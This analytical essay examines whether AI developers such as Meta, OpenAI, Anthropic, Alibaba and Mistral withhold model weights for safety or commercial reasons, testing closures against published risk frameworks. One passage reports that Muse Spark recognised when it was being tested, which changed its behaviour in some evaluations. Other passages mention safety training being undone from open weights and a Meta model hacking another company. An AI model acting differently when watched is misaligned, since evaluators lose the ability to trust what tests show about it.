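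To enforce a license, a developer has to learn of the breach, identify the user and persuade a court that the license binds that user. American courts haven't settled whether copyright protects weights. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) describes Meta's latest license as unproven in court and expects the company to pursue only egregious violations. He notes that almost no one obeys the rules requiring a product to credit the model inside it. Anyone can spot a missing credit by looking at the product, but developers are much less likely to detect a forbidden use on a private computer.

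A use restriction still has some effect through companies that host models for others. These companies have assets to lose and staff who read contracts, and a ban gives them grounds to cut off an abusive customer. This matters most for large models, which few people can run at home. But an attacker with enough money can avoid the hosts. For example, Meta's largest open Muse model runs on two high-end Mac desktops.

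A lawyer can add a ban on harmful uses to a license in an afternoon, and the developer can point to it after a scandal. If a developer worried about misuse would include a ban with probability 0.8, and a developer worried only about revenue would include it with probability 0.7, then including it favors the misuse motive by a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Leaving it out favors the revenue motive by 1.5 to 1, which is slightly more informative but still weak evidence. Stanford CRFM (2024) listed models released without any acceptable use policy, several under Apache 2.0 or MIT, and some of their developers advised against unsupervised use in the documentation instead. Developers who think a ban can't be enforced may sincerely prefer a warning. Z.ai, which released GLM-5.3 under the MIT license, may be one of them.

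A developer would look less careful if it judged a release safe because of a use restriction, since it couldn't enforce that restriction. Extra work on the model itself is somewhat better evidence of concern. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes additional safety training for the open version of Muse Spark. Lambert thinks this lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by about one point. That is a small loss, and anyone with the weights can undo the safety training by training the model again.

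Commercial clauses are easier to enforce because they target companies that are visible and worth suing. If a developer could reliably collect a share of every host's income through its license, it would lose much less money by publishing a flagship and would have less commercial reason to close it. Suppose a developer with only commercial motives would then close its flagship with probability 0.5, down from 0.9, while one that feared misuse would still do so with probability 0.9. Closing the flagship would then favor the safety explanation by 1.8 to 1, whereas without the license income it would favor neither explanation.

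For now the ratio stays close to 1, because withholding the weights protects revenue much more dependably than a contract that hasn't been tested in court. But Lambert reports that several prominent developers are using license terms to set up revenue-sharing agreements with companies that resell their models. If courts uphold those agreements, outsiders will be able to learn more about a developer's motives when it closes a model.

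### Meta from Llama to Muse

Meta has released some models openly, kept others closed, and given reasons for nearly every decision. The table lists each decision alongside changes in its models' capabilities and its market position at the time.

| Date | Step | Ability | Market position |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Publishes Llama 3.1 and argues for open models | Rising | Sells no access to models |
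| July 2025 | Promises care about what it opens | No new flagship | Behind, and spending heavily on a new lab |
| April 8, 2026 | Keeps Muse Spark closed | Higher, with biological risks flagged in training | Still behind the leaders |
| August 10, 2026 | Opens the small Muse Glimmer and promises Muse Spark 1.2 | Glimmer is well below the flagship | Sells access to Muse Spark |
| September 2, 2026 | Leaves open whether to publish Muse Spark 1.3 | Higher again | Close to the leaders |
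| October 12, 2026 | Keeps Muse Wonder closed | Higher again | Among the leaders |
| October 15, 2026 | Opens Muse Spark Open | Below the best free models | Has Muse Wonder to sell |

In a letter published with Llama 3.1, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would be safer because more people could inspect them, and that Meta needed technology no competitor controlled. He added that Meta didn't sell access to models, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue. In a podcast interview three months earlier, he had said that Meta would stop publishing a model if its abilities changed so much that releasing it became irresponsible. He had therefore named a commercial condition and a safety condition under which Meta might become less open. Both conditions had been met by the summer of 2026, so Meta's later closures are hard to attribute to either one.

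#### Caution before capability

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would bring new risks and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). The same day, he told financial analysts that some models had grown too large for most people to run, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. Like Sutskever's admission about competition, the remark to analysts is more credible than the written one, though it may also have pleased investors.

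Meta had no dangerous new model in July 2025. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed that April, and Zuckerberg later conceded that they were not on the trajectory Meta needed. A market lead therefore can't explain the timing of his caution, and neither can a rise in ability, although he could have been anticipating more capable models. But Meta's spending had risen. Meta had just hired Alexandr Wang to run a new laboratory, after a deal with his company reportedly worth about $15 billion.

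#### The closed Muse Spark

Meta kept the new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, proprietary. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that the Muse family would also include open models. Meta already planned to release a version of Spark itself under an open-source license, according to an Axios report excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta Debuts 'Muse Spark', First AI Model Under Alexandr Wang*.

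In June, Wang gave a safety reason for the closure. Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* quotes him as telling Bloomberg that the model "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology. This is better evidence than a general appeal to safety because he named a subject and a stage of training, and outside testers could check whether the finished model has the risky biology capability.

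This closure doesn't fit well with the prediction in *Open Weight Durability* that companies publish models while they trail and stop when they lead, because Meta was not leading. Even in July, its updated Muse Spark 1.1 trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagships on a coding leaderboard that Fortune (2026) cites. This mismatch slightly favors Wang's account.

But Meta had other commercial reasons to close Spark. It built the model into its own apps and had begun selling access by the summer. It also got training data from users. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* describes a much lower price for customers who let Meta train on their prompts and the model's answers. The weights are identical at both prices, so the discount is what Meta will pay for the data. Meta doesn't get this data from people who download a model and run it privately.

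#### Glimmer and the promise of more

On August 10, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta trained it on data generated by the closed Spark models, and that it beat similar-sized models from Google and Alibaba on half of about two dozen benchmarks. Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 license, which sets no revenue limit and lists no forbidden uses. Opening a small model puts little revenue at stake and is probably less dangerous, so Meta would have had reason to do it whether it closes other models for profit or for safety.

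The same day, Zuckerberg published a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he called balance of power "the foundation of safety" and objected to the idea that AI is safest in a few hands. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) notes that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Zuckerberg promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

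He also defended distillation, arguing that people should be free to "learn from anything you can observe" (quoted in ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). Two months later, Meta published a license whose conditions extend to the model's outputs. Lambert thinks this leaves it unclear whether developers can safely train other models on those outputs. The license makes it riskier for rivals to learn from Meta, even though the freedom Zuckerberg defended would let Meta learn from them.

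#### Spark 1.3 and Wonder

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2 without deciding whether to publish its weights. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports Wang's claims that the model was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of every current Chinese model. If he was right, publishing the weights would have given the public a more capable free model than any it had. A developer would have hesitated to do that whether it was worried about the added risk or about giving away its best product.

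A week later, in an interview described in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, Zuckerberg criticized laboratories that train more advanced models and don't release them. On October 12 Meta launched Muse Wonder, a stronger model, with closed weights. Three days later, Wang said that "because of both safety and capabilities" Meta would generally not open its most powerful models. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, considers this close to the opposite of what Zuckerberg had said. This slightly overstates the contrast, since Zuckerberg was objecting to models that nobody outside the lab can use, and he had added that not everything Meta does is open.

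Withholding weights conflicts mainly with his view of safety. In the interview he argued that if AI can hack computer systems, everyone should have an AI to defend their own, so a more dangerous model is a reason for wider access. If he believes this, danger is a weaker reason for Meta to withhold weights than it would be for Anthropic. If he doesn't, Meta's public statements about safety are less credible. He could reply that a service anyone can use gives people enough access, but someone securing a sensitive system may have to run the model on their own machines.

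Wang's phrase is also ambiguous. "Capabilities" could mean the value of a strong model to competitors, which would make the phrase an admission like Sutskever's about GPT-4. It could also mean that a strong model can do more harm, in which case he gave the same reason twice.

#### Muse Spark Open

The model that Meta opened on October 15 has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta says the model met the release thresholds in its own risk framework. Lambert thinks it is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with the extra safety training, which would mean Meta kept its August promise, though it took more than nine weeks. The model scored 39 on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined measure of ability, according to Mousicos (2026) in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, and Challenges China*. That was ahead of several Western open models but behind Moonshot's and Z.ai's best.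 Lambert places it above GLM-5.2 and below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

Since stronger models were already free, Spark Open probably added little risk, and Meta could not have charged much for it. As with OpenAI's gpt-oss, the choice of model fits both the safety and the commercial explanation. But it weakens any claim that Meta decides by a model's absolute danger, because Wang had cited biological risks in the original Spark, and extra safety training doesn't remove knowledge from a model. Between April and October, free rivals improved and Meta built better models to sell.

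The license is much more informative about Meta's motives than the choice of model. Meta calls its commercial terms "limited". According to Lambert, products must display "Built with Muse", and companies that make more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate license. That is $240 million a year, which a great many ordinary companies exceed, whereas Llama's limit of 700 million users affected only a handful of very large companies.

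In 2024 Zuckerberg said Meta could be generous with its models because it did not sell access to them. By October 2026 it did sell access, and it had added a limit to its license to match. The limit does nothing to prevent misuse. If a developer motivated only by safety would impose it with probability 0.15, perhaps to recover its costs, and a developer with a commercial motive would impose it with probability 0.6, the limit is evidence of a commercial motive with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1.

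That ratio concerns a model that Meta was willing to open. But a company that protects the income it earns from a model with stronger free competitors would surely want to protect the income it earns from Wonder, which has fewer. Commercial motives alone were therefore probably enough to keep Wonder closed. Safety concerns may also have been enough, but we can't tell from the license.

European law gave Meta another possible reason for the split. The EU's AI Act exempts free and open models from some of the documentation that developers owe regulators, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most powerful ones. Constantin points out that the law therefore rewards companies for opening weaker models and keeping the strongest closed. This could help explain why Glimmer came with a standard license. It explains Spark Open less well, because a license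 that requires larger companies to get Meta's permission probably doesn't qualify as free and open.

### Alibaba and Mistral AI

Alibaba has divided its models much as Meta has. In April 2025 it published its Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. That September it released the stronger Qwen3-Max only as a paid service. *Open weights are quietly closing up* reports that Alibaba has increasingly put new models on its own service first, and some only there.

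Alibaba adopted the same arrangement as Meta for a reason unrelated to danger. It wanted to earn money from cloud access, as Hwang reported. Small free models attract programmers, some of whom later pay for the large one. Many companies with no safety concern would therefore probably open their weaker models and sell their best, so Meta's doing so is little evidence that it was being careful.

Mistral AI, by contrast, has loosened the terms on its flagship models. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft and sold access to the first Mistral Large without releasing the weights. It released Large 2 for research only that July, and Large 3 for free under Apache 2.0 in December 2025. In October 2026 it announced Large 4, which scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, although Lambert noted on October 17 that the company had not yet released the weights. Each model was more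 capable than the last, so a company that closed models above a fixed level of danger would have released the earlier ones and closed the later ones.

Mistral AI's position relative to its competitors explains the change better. By the company's own account, the first Mistral Large trailed only GPT-4. Lambert estimates that by October 2026, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have beaten the best Western ones without Spark Open and another new American model. A flagship that trails free competitors is hard to sell, but releasing its weights can still attract customers who will pay for installation and support. Releasing it also adds less risk than it would have in 2024, so a developer that cared only about marginal risk might have made the same choices. But Mistral AI did not mention safety when it closed Mistral Large, so that motive is unlikely to explain its choices.

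### How a cautious company would choose

Meta's defenders can reply that a cautious company would also open only its weaker models. Opening those would spread the benefits at little risk, and the company would have no reason to publish the most dangerous one. This is a good reply, and a list of open and closed models can't refute it if the most capable models are always the closed ones. Outsiders need to know what makes the company change which models it keeps closed.

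As with GPT-4.1, a company that closes models out of caution should become willing to release one once an equally dangerous model is free, while a company with commercial motives should do so once it has something better to sell. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, both stronger than Spark Open, were free by the end of August 2026. Meta released Spark Open more than six weeks later, three days after it launched Wonder. Safety training could account for some of the delay, and companies like to announce models together, so the dates favor the commercial explanation by perhaps only 1.5 to 1.

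Muse Spark 1.3 will be a clearer test of whether Meta keeps models closed for safety or commercial reasons. Suppose a Chinese developer gives away a model that matches 1.3 in hacking and biology while Meta is still earning money from 1.3. If Meta then published 1.3, that would favor the safety explanation. Waiting until its customers had moved to a newer model would favor the commercial explanation.

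The way a company weakens a model before opening it could be just as revealing. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and AISI showed that leaving texts about dangerous biology out of a model's training data makes the knowledge hard to restore later, with little loss of general ability. A developer worried mainly about biological weapons could use that method to publish a version of its flagship that lacks knowledge of pathogens but is still excellent at writing code. A developer protecting its revenue would rather publish a model that is worse at everything, because programmers are the customers it wants to keep. Spark Open is closer to the second kind, although Meta had little time to retrain a model from scratch, and the method wouldn't help with hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

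Meta has also promised a procedure that could produce direct evidence. Axios reports that the company's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for model releases and to review whether releases meet them. If Meta asked the board about publishing Wonder's weights and the board refused on safety grounds, a published record of the refusal would strongly support Wang's explanation. If Meta never asked, someone had decided to keep the weights before any safety review could affect the decision.

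## Consistency with published risk thresholds

Meta promised that its board would review releases against safety criteria, and several developers have published such criteria in safety frameworks. These frameworks set risk thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or no release. When a developer says it closed a model because it was dangerous, outsiders can check whether the model had reached a level the developer had previously called dangerous.

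### What the frameworks require

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. All four companies have since revised their frameworks.

| Developer | Harms with a threshold | What the developer must do after crossing one | Rule on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Reduce the risk before release at the "High" level, and during development too at "Critical" | General rules on deployment |
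| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, loss of control | Approve a written case that release is safe, and tighten security | Guard them against theft |
| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Bring the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower" before release | Same standard for open and closed models |
| Anthropic | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Follow its own safeguard plans, and delay only in certain competitive situations | Guard them against theft |

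None of the four companies sets a separate threshold for publishing weights. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) comes closest, applying its standards to "open, controlled API access, or closed models". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) mentions weights only as something to protect. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for open release, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

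The frameworks still have implications for publishing weights. In May 2025 Anthropic explained that its main weapons scenario involves large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which it thought more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. Publishing the weights would give everyone such a model. Anthropic therefore couldn't consistently publish the weights of a model above its first weapons threshold, but its policy gives it no reason to withhold those of a model below every threshold.

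Meta's standard has a similar consequence. People who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so a model can be safe enough for the developer to sell access to it even when publishing its weights would be too dangerous. Outsiders need the developer's rating of the model without its removable safeguards to judge a decision about weights.

### The four-cell test

| | Weights closed | Weights open |
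|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossed | The closure fits the policy, but a developer protecting revenue would have closed the model too | The release contradicts the policy, unless the developer removed the dangerous ability itself |
| Threshold not crossed | The threshold was not the reason for the closure, so it was revenue or a worry the policy leaves out | The release fits the policy, and is good evidence of a safety motive if the model could have earned money |

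A closure is usually most informative about motive when the model is below all of the developer's published risk thresholds, because a commercial motive makes such a closure more likely than a safety motive does. Suppose a developer with only a safety motive would close such a model with probability 0.4, perhaps because of a danger its framework doesn't cover, and a developer with only a commercial motive would close it with probability 0.9. The closure then favors the commercial explanation by 2.25 to 1. If the model is above a threshold, both developers would almost certainly close it, so the ratio is about 1.

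These ratios assume that the developer honestly placed the model in the right cell. Outsiders can check this in three ways. One is to see whether the developer finished the evaluation before it decided, because tests finished in March can't explain a decision made in January. Release dates are public but decision dates rarely are, so a developer that wants credit for its tests should publish the decision date too.

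Outsiders can also check whether the developer changed the threshold shortly before the decision, and in which direction. Lowering the threshold can make a closure look required, while raising it can make a release look permitted. This check is less useful when revisions are frequent. Five versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026, so any decision in that period came at most 43 days after a revision. Outsiders should therefore count only changes to the threshold that matters for the model.

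Finally, they can ask whether independent testers agreed with the rating. Testers who had only the public version of a model, with its safeguards on, can't confirm what it could do without them.

### OpenAI's closures below "High"

OpenAI closed GPT-4 nine months before it had a risk framework, so a published threshold can't have been the reason. But in August 2024 it rated GPT-4o, a more capable successor, as medium risk, which its rules at the time allowed it to release. GPT-4 would presumably have scored no higher. This fits Sutskever's remark that safety was then a less important reason for secrecy than competition. However, the rating was for a model that OpenAI hosted itself, so it doesn't prove that publishing GPT-4 would have been safe.

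Until it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI had promised not to release any model above medium risk. According to Fortune (2025), it would now release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a critical-risk one if a rival had already released a similar model. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* notes that the company also cut its risk levels from four to two, High and Critical. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the new version "isn't much of a commitment".

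OpenAI first treated a model as High in July 2025, as a precaution against biological risk. By then it had withheld the weights of every flagship since GPT-3, including o3, which it judged in April 2025 to be below High in every category. GPT-4.1, released the same month, is a clearer example, because OpenAI withheld its weights while considering the model too ordinary to need a published risk assessment. The day after the release, OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its risk findings with each frontier model, but it published none for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier.

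The open-weight gpt-oss models of August 2025 belong in the opposite cell, among models opened below the threshold. OpenAI tested the larger model after retraining it for harm, as a malicious user might. It still fell short of the High threshold in biology and cybersecurity, though it might have been slightly better at biology than existing open models.

The gpt-oss release passes most of the checks. OpenAI announced in March that it intended to publish a model, postponed the release in July to run more safety tests, and finished them before publishing. It revised its rule in April, between the announcement and the release, but this probably didn't change the outcome, because a model below High would also have met the old rule. Outside experts, including METR, reviewed the testing method beforehand but did not vouch for the result. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and rejected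 others.

Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it treated as High in biology, and kept its weights private. Both decisions are what the framework implies. They would be stronger evidence of a safety motive if gpt-oss had been as valuable as o3, but OpenAI opened a model that matched free competitors.

By 2026 the threshold could no longer help distinguish safety motives from commercial ones. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, disclosed that the company could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI had come to that conclusion the night before. By September it was selling GPT-6 Astra with closed weights. Disclosing the finding before the release counts in OpenAI's favor, but any developer would have closed the weights of a model that dangerous and valuable.

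### Muse Spark and Meta's new framework

Keeping Muse Spark's weights closed is consistent with Meta's risk framework. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and "moderate or lower" with them. Many of the safeguards, such as detecting persistent abuse and watching users over time, work only while Meta runs the model. Meta judged the model safe enough for its own app, so the rating is a reason to withhold the weights but not the service. The rating also supports Alexandr Wang's later claim that the model had raised biological concerns during training.

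The same report weakens the argument that publishing Muse Spark would have added much danger. Meta tested the model on the steps where people trying to make weapons most often fail, and compared it with three unnamed open models.

| Meta's test | Muse Spark | Best open model | Other two open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0 and 0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 and 29.0 |
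| Carrying out the operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 and 33.0 |

The best open model outperformed Muse Spark in biology, matched it on carrying out the operation, and trailed it only in chemistry. A developer that cared only about marginal risk would have had a strong reason to close Muse Spark because of chemistry but a weak one because of biology, the subject Wang named.

Meta also changed its framework when it closed the model, publishing the new version on April 8, 2026, the day it launched Muse Spark. In the earlier version, the thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. In the new one, they depend on whether it would "substantially contribute" to one, which is easier to satisfy. A company looking for an excuse to close a model would lower its threshold this way, but so would a company that had grown more worried about the risks. The change may not have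 mattered for Muse Spark, because the old version already defined its "high" rating by how much help a model gives.

It isn't clear when Meta finished the evaluation. Meta says it ran its tests before deployment, but its report is dated April 28, 20 days after the launch. Apollo Research, an independent tester, found that Muse Spark recognized when it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had examined before. Meta found that this affected behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which tested dangerous abilities. None of the independent testers named in Meta's summary confirmed the "high" rating.

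Meta's earlier open models are harder to judge. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without any public assessment against the framework it had issued that February. The blog post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* had described the framework as mostly a promise not to release the weights of dangerous models. Without a public assessment, outsiders can't tell whether Meta kept that promise.

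Meta says Muse Spark Open met its thresholds, but users can undo the model's extra safety training. If the underlying model still had as much weapons knowledge as the one Meta rated "high risk" in April, the release belongs in the cell for models opened above a threshold. Meta could clarify this by publishing its rating of Spark Open after a determined attempt to strip the safeguards, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

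### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Until 2026 Anthropic's written policy was the strictest of the four. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, under the original version Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

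Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that unilateral promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that a careful developer that stopped alone would let careless ones set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

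Anthropic kept narrower promises to delay. If it has a model that could largely automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or it loses its lead. It also promises to delay if all its competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. In every other situation, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

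Critics saw the revision as a broken commitment. Mowshowitz reports that some outsiders now think AI companies' safety promises are worthless. He thought a headline blaming competitive pressure was oversimplified but not wrong. The timing also looks bad, because on February 10, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic (2026) had admitted that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

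But Anthropic had planned the change well before then. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts significant responsibility for it and says he had been pushing for it for about a year. He thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He also concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. As with Mistral AI's investor pitch, the early date makes it unlikely that the latest model caused the decision.

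The revision is better evidence of how Anthropic handles promises that conflict with its business than of why it keeps weights closed. Competition led it to loosen a promise that might have stopped it from selling models, while it kept withholding weights, which protects its sales. If a developer motivated by safety would loosen such a promise with probability 0.4, and one motivated by revenue with probability 0.7, the change favors the commercial explanation by 1.75 to 1. That ratio applies to decisions about training and selling models, and it should count for less in a dispute about weights because Anthropic never promised to publish any.

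Anthropic changed its thresholds again that year. In April it specified that the threshold for automated research meant doubling the overall rate of AI progress, not just researchers' productivity. In July it added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research but overall progress was constant or slowing. Both changes make the threshold harder to reach, which is the opposite of what a company would want if it were using its framework to justify secrecy. They look more like an attempt to avoid burdensome duties, or simply to define something that Anthropic says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

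In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects that the May revision of the threshold for novel weapons limits it to whether a model can replace scarce human experts, and leaves out other ways a model might help. But Anthropic also made the threshold easier to meet by lowering the scale of harm that counts, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable with it.

Independent testers partly agreed with Anthropic's ratings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had no complaint about how the company presented its evidence, but criticized the argument for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR reviewed the report as it stood in late April, after Anthropic had made the decisions the report covers. Anthropic's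 current policy requires a full outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information outside researchers would need. It also requires a review, which may be private, whenever the trust that can elect a majority of Anthropic's board asks for one.

### Caution below a threshold

Developers have three good replies to the four-cell test, and the most persuasive is that they worry about a danger before they set a threshold for it. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although hacking was one of the main dangers that AI developers worried about in 2026. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says cyber risk caused more of the changes in Anthropic's report than anything else, affecting its sections on monitoring, distillation, data retention and the security of weights. Meta's framework had no section on loss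 of control until April 2026. A developer may therefore close a model over a danger it hasn't yet written into its framework.

Outsiders can test this reply when the developer updates its framework. If it closed an old model over a danger it had not yet defined, the model should cross the new threshold for that danger. Anthropic's early models do not seem to have done so. In 2024 the company wrote that models under its basic safeguards, which then meant all of its models, had not reached "potentially harmful Capability Thresholds". It has since rewritten its thresholds several times without placing those models above any of them. In February 2026 it still listed Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, as needing only the basic safeguards. It has not published the weights of any of these models, so a delay in defining thresholds can't fully explain why it keeps its older models closed.

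Developers can also reply that evaluations are uncertain. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule out a danger, without having demonstrated one. Even a developer that trusted its tests would need more certainty to publish weights than to sell access, because it can't take published weights back. Suppose releasing a harmless model is worth 1 unit to the public. A dangerous model would do 5 units of harm if the developer hosted it and withdrew it after the first incident, and 50 if anyone could download it. A developer weighing expected harm against expected benefit would host the model if the chance of danger was below about 17%, but publish it only if the chance was below about 2%. If testing left a 10% doubt, selling access and withholding the weights would be the right decision on safety grounds alone.

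This reasoning applies to models just below a threshold but is less convincing for models far below one. By late 2026, GPT-4o and Claude 3 were more than two years old, and free models had surpassed both. The chance that either would add 50 units of harm was surely very small.

The remaining reply is that caution below a threshold isn't hypocrisy, because a threshold is a minimum. Anthropic's policy explicitly leaves it free to pause at other times, and it did so in November 2026, when Amodei announced that it had delayed training and paused general releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Because he named a specific safeguard, outsiders can later check whether Anthropic resumes releases when the classifiers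 improve or when a rival overtakes it.

Such caution may also be good for business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise may have had little to do with the delay if investors had heard the rumors, spread among AI industry insiders over the weekend, that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, the rise is not evidence that shareholders saw the delay as a sacrifice. The delay was also at least partly connected to the policy. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, Anthropic had activated part of its framework by the day its shares began trading, 11 days earlier.

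So a closure below a threshold is evidence against the claim that the threshold required it, and weaker evidence against a safety motive in general. The 0.4 probability used above already allows for these replies. A probability of 0.8 might be fairer for a model barely under a threshold, which would lower the ratio to about 1.1. For a model that several free models have surpassed, 0.2 might be fairer, which would raise the ratio to 4.5.

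### Do companies keep their promises?

A framework can explain a closure only if the company follows it. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched a related set of promises, eight voluntary commitments the companies had made to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On the promise to secure unreleased weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

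The scores are low partly because the researchers could credit only what companies disclosed, and a company has good reason not to describe its security in detail. But a developer that withholds its weights for fear of misuse should care a great deal about preventing their theft, and it could describe its security in general terms, or let an outside auditor confirm it, without helping a thief. A developer worried only about revenue would also want to prevent theft, so poor security would count against both explanations, but good security alone wouldn't reveal the motive.

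The frameworks also fall well short of good practice. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues graded 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The scores don't measure whether companies kept their promises, but vague promises are easier to keep. For example, OpenAI's rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" a risk leaves the company to decide what is sufficient.

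In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Critics have since complained that it missed a risk discussion its policy required for Mythos. Anthropic has also met some targets early. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on October 6 it met a goal for testing its own safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic itself assessed both the 2024 lapses and the safeguards goal, and the goals in its roadmap are public targets rather than firm commitments.

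Research on climate targets suggests that companies face few consequences for missing voluntary goals. Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 companies that promised to cut their emissions by 2020. About 9% reported missing their targets, and another 31% stopped mentioning them. News media covered only three of the failures. AI companies get far more attention, and reporters noticed Anthropic's revision at once. But when a company quietly stops publishing a rating, as Meta did with its 2025 models, outsiders can report only that the rating is missing. They should conclude that a closure or release followed a framework only when the developer has published the rating that the framework called for.

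## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as a test case

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners, explained why, and named the condition on which it would open equally capable models to everyone. Nine weeks later it announced that it had met the condition. Most closures give outsiders much less to check. But Anthropic never offered anyone the weights, so the case can only show why it limited access. Even if it delayed access purely for safety, that would not show whether it would publish its weights if it had nothing to sell.

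### From internal use to general release

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic begins using Mythos Preview internally |
| March | Fortune reveals the model after a data leak; some partners already have access or soon get it |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and limits it to about 50 organizations |
| June 1 | Anthropic files confidentially for a share offering |
| June 2 | Anthropic adds about 150 organizations |
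| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone, with filters, and Mythos 5 to partners |
| June 12 | The US government restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| August 14 | Anthropic discloses a stronger "Model 2" that it does not plan to release |
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 with looser filters on hacking and biology |

Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and many had been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent and $125 per million the model wrote.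 Anthropic did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it hoped to offer equally capable models to everyone once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. It would try those safeguards first on a weaker model.

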